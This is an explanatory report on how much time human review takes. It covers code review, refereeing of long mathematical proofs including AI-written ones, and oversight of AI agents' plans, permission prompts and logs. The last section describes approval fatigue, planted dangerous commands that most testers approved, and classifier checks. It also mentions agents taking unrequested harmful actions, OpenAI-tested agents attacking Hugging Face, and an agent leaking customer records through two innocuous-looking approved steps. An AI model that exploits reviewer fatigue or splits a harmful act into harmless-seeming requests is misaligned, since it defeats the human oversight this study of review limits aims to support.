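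A much larger set of reviews comes from Cisco, where 50 developers used a tool from Smart Bear Software for ten months to review every change to a teleconferencing product. Smart Bear, which sells the tool, summarized the results in an article for CM Crossroads. It recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It adds that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. According to a passage from the full study that Conley quotes on his blog, reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

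Cisco's developers often ignored those limits. They reviewed 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines each, which is more than three times the recommended maximum.

The article also tells reviewers to expect about 15 defects an hour. If they really do find defects at a steady hourly rate, their pace fixes how many they find in a given amount of code:

defects found per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × 15 / lines per hour.

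If a reviewer found 15 defects an hour at any speed, they would find 50 per 1,000 lines at 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. Reviewing faster would therefore leave more defects in the code without finding more per hour. The hourly rate must eventually fall as reviewers slow down, because the remaining defects become rarer and harder to find.

Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, compared NASA inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages an hour with inspections that did not. Those that kept to it found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. The increase in defects found appears mainly in records from before 1995, when inspections at the recommended pace found an average of 15.6 defects and the others 7.4. From 1995 onwards the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, too close to count as a difference. Only 23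 of the later inspections kept to the pace, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers a pace, so pace and detection may be linked for other reasons. A reviewer who finds many defects has to stop and record them, which slows the review down. A very large change may also contain long stretches of routine code with few defects, so people read it faster and find less. Smart Bear's article addresses neither possibility and refers readers to the company's book for its statistical methods. Even so, pace probably makes some difference, because a reviewer who spends less time on each line has less chance to work out what it does.

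The rates give very different times for the refund agent's pull request:

| Basis | Lines an hour | Hours for 3,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading once, at prose speed | 1,430 | 2.1 |
| Smart Bear's upper limit | 500 | 6 |
| Aetna's inspections, per person | 306 | 9.8 |
| Kemerer and Paulk's upper limit | 200 | 15 |
| Fagan's rates for systems software, per person | 68 | 44 |

A full team of four working at Fagan's systems rates would spend 176 hours on the agent's one night of work.

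### Small changes

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that few companies adopted formal inspection, because developers and managers objected to the time and cost. Lighter methods that need no meeting, such as pull-request review, have become the norm.

Code reviews at Google usually cover very small changes. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the company's practice through 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the logs of nine million reviewed changes. The median change alters 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter of changes have more than one reviewer. The median review takes less than four hours, including the time the change spends waiting, and a typical developer reviews about four changes a week.

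At 300 lines an hour, a 24-line change takes about five minutes to review. The agent's 3,000 lines equal 125 changes of that size, as many as a typical Google developer reviews in seven months.

Splitting the pull request into 125 pieces would not shorten the reading, because 125 reviews of five minutes each still add up to about ten hours. It would let the engineer merge each piece as she finished reviewing it, and she could understand each one by itself if it had a single purpose. But small changes also help because the author can use feedback on one when writing the next. A human author who hears on Monday that the design is wrong can write Tuesday's change differently. By the time the engineer reads the agent's fifth piece, the agent has already built the other 120, and if she rejects the fifth, she may have to throw away everything that depends on it. To get the full benefit, the agent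 would have to wait for her review of each piece before writing the next, and so work at her pace.

### How much of the time goes on understanding

At Fagan's rates, each inspector of 1,000 lines of systems code spends eight hours preparing and six hours forty minutes in the meeting, so preparation takes 55% of the time. At Aetna it took 43%. Fagan writes that inspectors prepare in order to understand the program's intent and logic, and they find far fewer errors while preparing than in the meeting. Roughly half of an inspector's time therefore goes on understanding the program before the main search for errors begins. The total share spent on understanding is probably higher, since the coder spends the meeting explaining the program to the others.

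Modern reviewers have the same difficulty. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. They concluded that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing. Developers reached that understanding in many ways, but the review tools of the time supported few of them. Finding defects was the main reason people did reviews, yet reviews were less about defects than they expected. Much of the value came from spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and suggesting other solutions.

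The defects that reviewers find also often concern how easy the code is to understand. Mäntylä and Lassenius's *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify. This makes the rate of 15 defects an hour less alarming, because only about four of the 15 might affect how the program behaves. But a team that skips these comments to save time will have code that takes longer to review later.

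Fagan's teams also had the advantage that the person who wrote the code was in the room. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a causal theory from what practitioners write about reviewing code in the age of AI. According to the theory, a reviewer who doesn't know the intent behind a piece of code has to reconstruct it, which takes longer than checking the code against a known intent. Reviewers also lose motivation when nobody can recover the reasons behind the code. One practitioner complained that "reviewing 5k lines of AI-generated code after the fact is miserable". People who are annoyed are probably more likely to post, so these opinions are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

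The engineer knows the main intent because she gave the agent its task. But she doesn't know why the agent made each of the smaller decisions along the way, such as rounding to the nearest penny before splitting a refund rather than after. She can ask the agent, but then she has to check its answer too.

### Reviewers' experience of AI-written code

The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some idea of how common these problems are at one company. In July and August 2026 they emailed 28,130 people there who had recently commented on code, and about 9% responded. A few hundred developers who had worked before AI-written code arrived answered each question about how their reviewing had changed. Apart from meeting more authors who could not explain their own changes, they reported the following.

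| Change since AI-assisted coding | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| I spend more effort verifying that the change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
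| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

Some of these problems are frequent as well as growing. Among respondents, 47% said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. The figure was 35% for reviews that were less thorough than they wanted and 27% for subtly incorrect code, such as the fix that broke the mail view. Interviewees said such code often passes its tests.

Some code review problems have become less common with AI. Among survey respondents, 47% said descriptions that leave out needed context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. Respondents also saw the same mistakes repeated slightly less often. The 24 interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents on several points, including repeated mistakes and authors who ignore comments. The researchers recruited most of them for having the heaviest review loads, so they may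 have been describing conditions that other developers will face if review volumes keep rising.

Most respondents reported a shift towards design and intent, which has two causes that are hard to separate. Some interviewees said that AI tools now deal with the small faults and leave people free to think about the design. Others said that they had too much to review and had to choose what to look at. One of them used to have the patience to read line by line, until "a switch flipped" and he lost it. Both groups would agree that they now concentrate on higher-level concerns, but AI tools have checked the details only for the first group.

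### Faster with AI, but no further ahead

Among developers at the company who responded, 82% had used AI to help them review code. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 68% said AI made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower, while 78% said it made their reviewing better and 4% said worse.

If AI speeds up review, the people who use it should find it easier to keep up, but Newman and colleagues found that none of their four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. The measures were whether and how often people had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-written comments on changes they reviewed. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, though the link was weak (an effect size of 0.16, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one).

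The survey doesn't show whether AI helped, because developers with more code to review are more likely to try it. Suppose one developer has 20 changes a week to review and uses an AI reviewer, while another has eight and doesn't. If AI saves the first developer a quarter of the work, she still has the equivalent of 15 changes and will report more difficulty than the other. AI use would then be associated with difficulty in the survey, even though AI helped her. The interviews suggest that this happened, since one developer wrote a review agent only after realizing that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews.

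AI may help with each review while the team still falls behind. If AI cuts the time per change by a third but the number of changes doubles, total review time rises by a third. Respondents may also be wrong about their speed, because the survey asked for their impressions and did not time them. A company could test these explanations by giving AI review tools to randomly chosen teams and comparing their backlogs and missed faults with those of other teams. Missed faults matter as much as backlogs, because 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

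### Which lines deserve the time

The median respondent in the survey reviews code for six to ten hours a week. A ten-hour review of the refund code would take the engineer all of that time, spread over seven to ten sittings of 60 to 90 minutes, so she can't keep up if the agent runs every night.

Not all of the 3,000 lines need the same attention. A mistake in the wording of a confirmation email matters less than a mistake in the amount that leaves the shop's bank account. 57% of reviewers told Newman and colleagues that they had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% said they assess the risk before deciding how closely to read.

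Selective review can save a lot of time, but it works well only if the engineer can tell in advance where the serious faults are likely to be. Suppose the pull request contains ten serious faults, and a careful reading at 200 lines an hour catches six out of ten. Reading everything takes 15 hours and catches six faults. Reading only the 600 lines that handle money takes three hours. If nine of the faults are in those lines, she catches between five and six of them. If only five are, she catches three, and the five in the lines she skipped go into the shop's software.

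Reviewers used to decide how closely to read code partly by who wrote it. They read a careful colleague's code quickly and a new recruit's slowly. One interviewee said that this no longer works when he can't tell how much of the code a colleague wrote themselves, so he now reviews every change as closely as he would an intern's.

The engineer can check some lines without reading them. If the agent says that 800 of the 3,000 lines only rename a variable, she can have an ordinary editing tool make the same change to the old code and compare the results. If they match, she has 2,200 lines left and hasn't had to trust the agent. She can't do this for lines that change what the program does, which are the most likely to contain serious faults.

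A reviewer could also use the agent's report to decide where to look. In Smart Bear's study of code review at Cisco, authors had added notes to guide reviewers in about 15% of reviews, and those reviews found hardly any defects. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have merely confirmed the claims in the notes and stopped thinking. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or looked at other parts of the code. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey also rated self-review by authors as one of the most helpful practices.

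Those programmers were people who had to answer to their colleagues for the code, and an agent may not catch its own mistakes by writing a report. Newman and colleagues also warn that any tool that directs reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding defects for themselves. The engineer can guard against this by choosing which 600 lines to review before she opens the report. She can search the code for every place that sends money to a customer or changes the balance on a voucher, review those places first, and then check whether the report mentions them.

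## The time it takes to referee long proofs

The engineer can skim the wording of a confirmation email because a mistake there doesn't affect the refunds. In a proof, one false step leaves everything that depends on it unproven. Mathematicians therefore have more reason than most reviewers to read every line, but their journals often don't require it.

### What a referee checks

When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal's editor usually sends it to one or two specialists. These referees work unpaid and anonymously, and fit the job around their own research. They advise the editor on whether the result is new, interesting enough for the journal, and correct.

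Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed editors for *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010) and found no common rule about how closely a referee must check proofs. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in a 2008 opinion piece for the American Mathematical Society that the typical referee reads the introduction and the statements of the theorems, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if nothing looks wrong.

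A conscientious referee concentrates on the steps that are new or look risky, tries the theorem on examples where she knows the answer, and asks whether the method is strong enough to give the result. She usually trusts the theorems the paper cites and seldom reruns its computer calculations. The author is still responsible for any error she misses.

According to the American Mathematical Society's figures on delays at research journals, the median time from submission to acceptance is commonly between six months and a year, and longer at some journals. Most of that time is waiting, because a paper may sit with a referee for months before she spends a few days on it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how long a careful reading takes.

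### How mathematicians read a proof

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out why each line followed from the one before. A proof may go from "n² is even" to "n is even" without giving a reason, and the reader has to supply it.

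In a study published in 2008, Keith Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short proofs in number theory. When they couldn't see why a line followed, they sometimes wrote a small proof of their own and sometimes tested the line with a few numbers. Both methods take time, and it's hard to predict how much from the length of the text, because a reader can spend an afternoon checking a one-line claim.

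Mathematicians also disagree about whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Weber, Alcock and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, showed 109 of them a short argument from undergraduate calculus. It starts from the rule that, for any k other than −1,

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1) + a constant.

As k approaches −1, the fraction approaches ln x, so the argument's conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. This is true, but the argument relies on the limit of the integrals being equal to the integral of the limit, which is sometimes false and needs a justification.

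Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after the researchers showed them the objection. They had apparently accepted it because they thought an author could leave that step to the reader, not because they had overlooked something, so giving them more time would not have produced agreement. However, the proof was only a few lines long, and specialists refereeing papers in their own field may share stricter standards.

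### Kepler, Fermat, Poincaré and abc

In August 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. *Annals of Mathematics* recruited about a dozen referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years, he reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that the referees would never be able to do so, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the main part of the proof in 2005.

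The proof was too long for these referees to check completely, and most of it was in a form that people cannot read. Their 99% certainty was also a judgement rather than a measurement. Hales was dissatisfied enough to spend the next decade leading a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was more readable and ran to 200 pages. He announced it in Cambridge in June 1993, and the journal that received the manuscript divided it among six referees. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer going through his chapter line by line and emailing Wiles whenever he didn't follow a step. Wiles answered each question quickly until late August, when Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and his argument for that limit was incomplete. He repaired the proof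 in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor, and *Annals of Mathematics* published it in May 1995.

The methods in Wiles's proof were new, so even an expert had to learn them before he could check them. Wiles later told the writer Simon Singh that another mathematician would need to study that part of the manuscript for two or three months just to understand the mistake. Katz had followed Wiles's lectures on the same material that spring without noticing anything wrong. He found the gap when he began asking for the reason behind every line.

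Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about the shapes that three-dimensional spaces can take, was much shorter. He posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003, 68 pages in all, and never sent them to a journal. He left out many steps that he considered routine. Three pairs of mathematicians spent about three years filling them in, and each pair released an account in 2006. The one by John Morgan and Gang Tian was nearly 500 pages long. The teams found gaps and small mistakes, but Perelman's own methods could fix them all.

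Mathematicians still disagree about the fourth proof. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long together, which he said proved the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three whole numbers a, b and c when a + b = c. The papers depend on a theory and vocabulary he had developed largely alone over many years, and few people were willing to spend years learning them. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and concluded that one crucial step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, had no valid justification. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. Few mathematicians changed their minds when a journal published by his institute printed the papers in 2021, a decision he took no part in.

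An organization can add review capacity only by adding people who can follow the work, and for very original work there may be almost no such people. Three teams could work on Perelman's papers at once because many geometers already knew the tools he used. Mochizuki's papers had few potential readers, and each new reader had to learn the theory first.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 372 are families of related results, and one family can include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.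 On average, each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. It keeps the earlier versions public so readers can see what changed.

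Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing *Scientific American*. If OpenAI's account is right, the audit could have taken place before publication.

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in *Information Age* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. But the quality varies.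 Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

Before anyone can referee the collection, someone has to decide which manuscripts are worth reading. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him. Only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarizes his options as reading work that may be wrong, waiting for someone else to read it, or waiting for a machine-checked version.

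OpenAI said it had machine-checked versions of 300 of the main results, written in the proof assistant Lean. That is about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without a Lean version.

Journal editors normally protect referees from this kind of load. They can reject an unreadable paper in a few minutes, and the author then has to rewrite it or give up. OpenAI published everything at once, so the work of sorting, deciphering and checking fell to whoever cared about each problem. The company says it will fund workshops on understanding AI results and improve the writing in future releases. That may help, but people can choose not to attend a workshop on a badly written paper.

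### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced a much longer proof on 26 October. It claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists as rigorous mathematics. This is one part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI did not claim to have proved the other part, that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

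The written proof was 1,147 pages long and was not public at first. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI had given it to five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. At 400 words a page, reading it once at the average speed for prose would take 32 hours. Checking a proof can take much longer than reading it, since Katz needed a summer for one chapter of Wiles's 200-page proof.

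The committee avoided most of that reading. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), OpenAI had also supplied the proof in Lean, so a computer could check the steps. The physicists were checking that the definitions and the theorem in the code meant what physicists and mathematicians normally mean by them, and that the code agreed with the written version.

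On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied and released the code, which is about a million lines long. They added that "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Kepler referees had spent four years on a shorter text and could not certify it.

Even this narrower review found two problems. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Checking each step by computer would not have revealed either problem.

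With the same statement, the committee released everything else it held, including the 1,147 pages, and marked each item as unassessed. Critics had objected to the secrecy. The members still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets the public receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes, but they now say the physics community should decide on such a policy.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI's proof does not solve half of the prize problem because it shows only "weak existence". The official problem description, which he quotes, excludes weak existence unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence typically takes a series of approximations and shows that some of them converge to a limit, but establishes little about the limit. Arthur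 Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description, sits on the committee, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a careless reading of the rules.

Woit is a hostile critic who calls the written proof "slop", but this objection is specific and other experts can test it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he also says the assessments of the remaining material are very incomplete. OpenAI described part of that material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, but Woit points out that this part lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

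The Yang–Mills review is evidence against a strict version of premise 2, that someone must understand an output before anyone approves it. Five people approved a theorem on good grounds without fully understanding its proof. However, they had to understand the theorem itself, which experts still dispute.

### Where the errors turn up

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives some referees more time than others and counts the errors they find. In theory, more readers should help a great deal. If each reader independently has a chance p of noticing an error, the chance that n readers all miss it is

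(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, five readers would all miss it about 17% of the time and ten readers about 3%.

Readers of a proof tend to assume that others have checked it, so their checks are not independent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, described the effect in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. From 1993, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that a key lemma was false. He found the error himself in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

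In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument that a theorem in another of Voevodsky's papers, co-written about a decade earlier, could not be true. Simpson did not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013.

So extra time seems to help when the reader spends it demanding reasons, as Katz and Deligne did. Years of people reading, citing and teaching a paper add less assurance that it is correct than one might expect.

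There is no reliable error rate for published mathematics as a whole. Journals print corrections, but the number of corrections depends on how often authors admit errors as well as how often they make them. Formal checking has begun to provide better figures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups. That is about two per paper, though the 47 may include only papers in which Axiom found errors. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts early on, or 2.4%. The true share with errors is probably higher, since few people had read most of them.

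Axiom's result suggests that small errors are common and rarely matter. A mathematician who understands why a theorem is true can usually repair a bad line in its proof, which is one reason the field has managed with such light refereeing. It is less clear that this will work for an AI-written proof that nobody understands.

Most of the serious errors that historians and mathematicians recall were found after publication, when somebody tried to extend a theorem, teach it or combine it with another, and got an impossible answer. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood, working on the same problem, found the flaw. These examples make refereeing look worse than it is, because the errors that referees catch before publication seldom become known. But they show that people keep testing a published proof for as long as they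 work with it.

AI-written results may get less of this testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, observed that OpenAI's results were producing "many fewer seminars, workshops, collaborations" than traditional breakthroughs do. If few people lecture on these proofs or build on them, errors could remain for a long time in any that no machine has checked.

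## Approving an agent's plans and reading its logs

People reviewing an agent's plan may have no agreed statement of what it must achieve, whereas mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is valid usually agree on what it is supposed to prove. Reviewers also can't test the plan, because there is nothing to run yet, and its worst faults often lie in consequences that the text doesn't mention.

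Suppose the refund agent writes a 300-word plan before it starts, and one step is to move all refunds to the new code and delete the old code. The engineer can read the plan in little more than a minute and find nothing wrong with it. But the accounts department's monthly report uses the old code and will stop working. She can find this fault only if she already knows about the report or thinks to search for other uses of the old code. Other choices have no right answer. For example, whether to switch every customer at once or start with one in 20 depends on how much money the shop is willing to risk.

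A reviewer can step in before the agent starts, while it works, or after it has finished. Changing a sentence in a plan takes almost no effort, whereas rejecting 3,000 finished lines wastes a night's work. But the agent may run into something the plan didn't cover, and the reviewer's approval doesn't settle what it should do then.

If a supervisor approves each action separately, she sees the exact command but little of its context. The agent might ask to copy some customer records into a temporary folder, and an hour later ask to publish that folder as test results. Each request looks ordinary, but together they put customers' records on the internet. If she reads the log the next morning, she can see the whole sequence, but by then she can only repair the damage.

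### Plans that looked right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a study in which 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with faulty ones, and asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

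These are the results for the two groups that could not edit the plans. The last column covers only the group that could not change the actions either.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct result without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 80–89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Faulty | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
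| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the faulty plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, a rule the study's tutorial had explained, so it always missed one of the transactions.

The credit card plan is a less convincing example of misplaced trust. It was faulty by the researchers' standard but usually led to the right result, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

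Across all the groups, trust in a plan was almost uncorrelated with its quality (0.06). Trust correlated more strongly with how risky the task seemed (−0.29), so people were more wary of tasks that sounded dangerous than of bad plans. Participants with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 on a five-point scale to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing improved the currency plan, but only 10–13% of the participants who could edit it got a correct result. Editing made all three correct plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

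Approving individual actions worked better on the trip to Japan, where the mistake appeared as a specific itinerary that people could compare with the request. Among those with unedited plans, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, but approving actions did not reliably improve results across the six tasks. People who took part in planning and execution also found the work more demanding.

The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and none of their own money was at stake. People would probably check a plan for their own savings more carefully. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model. Newer models write better plans, which should leave fewer faults to find, but that doesn't show that people would be better at finding them.

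Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These users know their own projects and may have strong views about how to do the work. They can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because the plan made them realize that they had asked for the wrong thing. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many faulty ones they approve.

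### Two hundred requests a day

A permission prompt pauses an agent and asks the user to allow one action, such as running a command. Under Claude Code's original default settings, every command and file change required approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a user therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. If the engineer went to bed, the refund agent would stop at its first permission prompt and wait until morning.

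Anthropic estimates that users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. If the engineer has 200 and spends five seconds on each, she needs about 17 minutes. At two minutes each, she needs 6 hours 40 minutes, most of her working day.

Five seconds is enough to read a short command, but often not enough to find out what it will do. A reviewer can quickly read a command to delete every refund marked "pending", but to know whether it is safe, she may have to check how many refunds have that mark and whether customers are still waiting for any of them. If she has 200 requests to review, she could spend two minutes on each of the 20 that delete something or move money, and five seconds on each of the other 180. That would take 55 minutes, but she would have to recognize the dangerous requests at a glance, and she might miss one that looks harmless, such as a request to copy records into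 a temporary folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post gives the figure as 97%.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its paid plans have used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a separate AI check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones.

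Users who turn off the prompts may still be careful. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, which found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of that study, includes the caveat that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product. Watching the agent and interrupting it can be a reasonable form of oversight, but only while the user is awake and at the screen.

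### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate is what one would expect if users were inattentive, but also if nearly all the requests were safe. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of safe requests that a user approves, and f the share of dangerous ones that she approves. Then

approval rate = (1 − d) × s + d × f.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the user approves 97% of the safe ones and rejects the rest because she wants something done differently. Her overall approval rate is 96.9% if she catches every dangerous request and 97.0% if she catches none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating f, the rate of false approvals (approvals of something review was meant to stop).

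Measuring false approvals requires planting requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

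The testers were even less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, rejecting only six of the 116. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few difficult requests a day might pay more attention to each, but the study didn't test that.

The experiment is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands while clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence about how programmers behave at work. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product.

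Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

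### Reading a log of 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out what had happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days.

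The available records included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. At ten seconds each, the messages and files alone would have taken about 194 hours to review, which is more than the 180 hours that three people would work in six ten-hour days.

The transcripts were far longer. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, the whole set contained about 975 million words, which would take one person 68,000 hours to read at 238 words a minute. If the three investigators had spent all of their 180 hours reading, they could have read about a quarter of one percent of the set.

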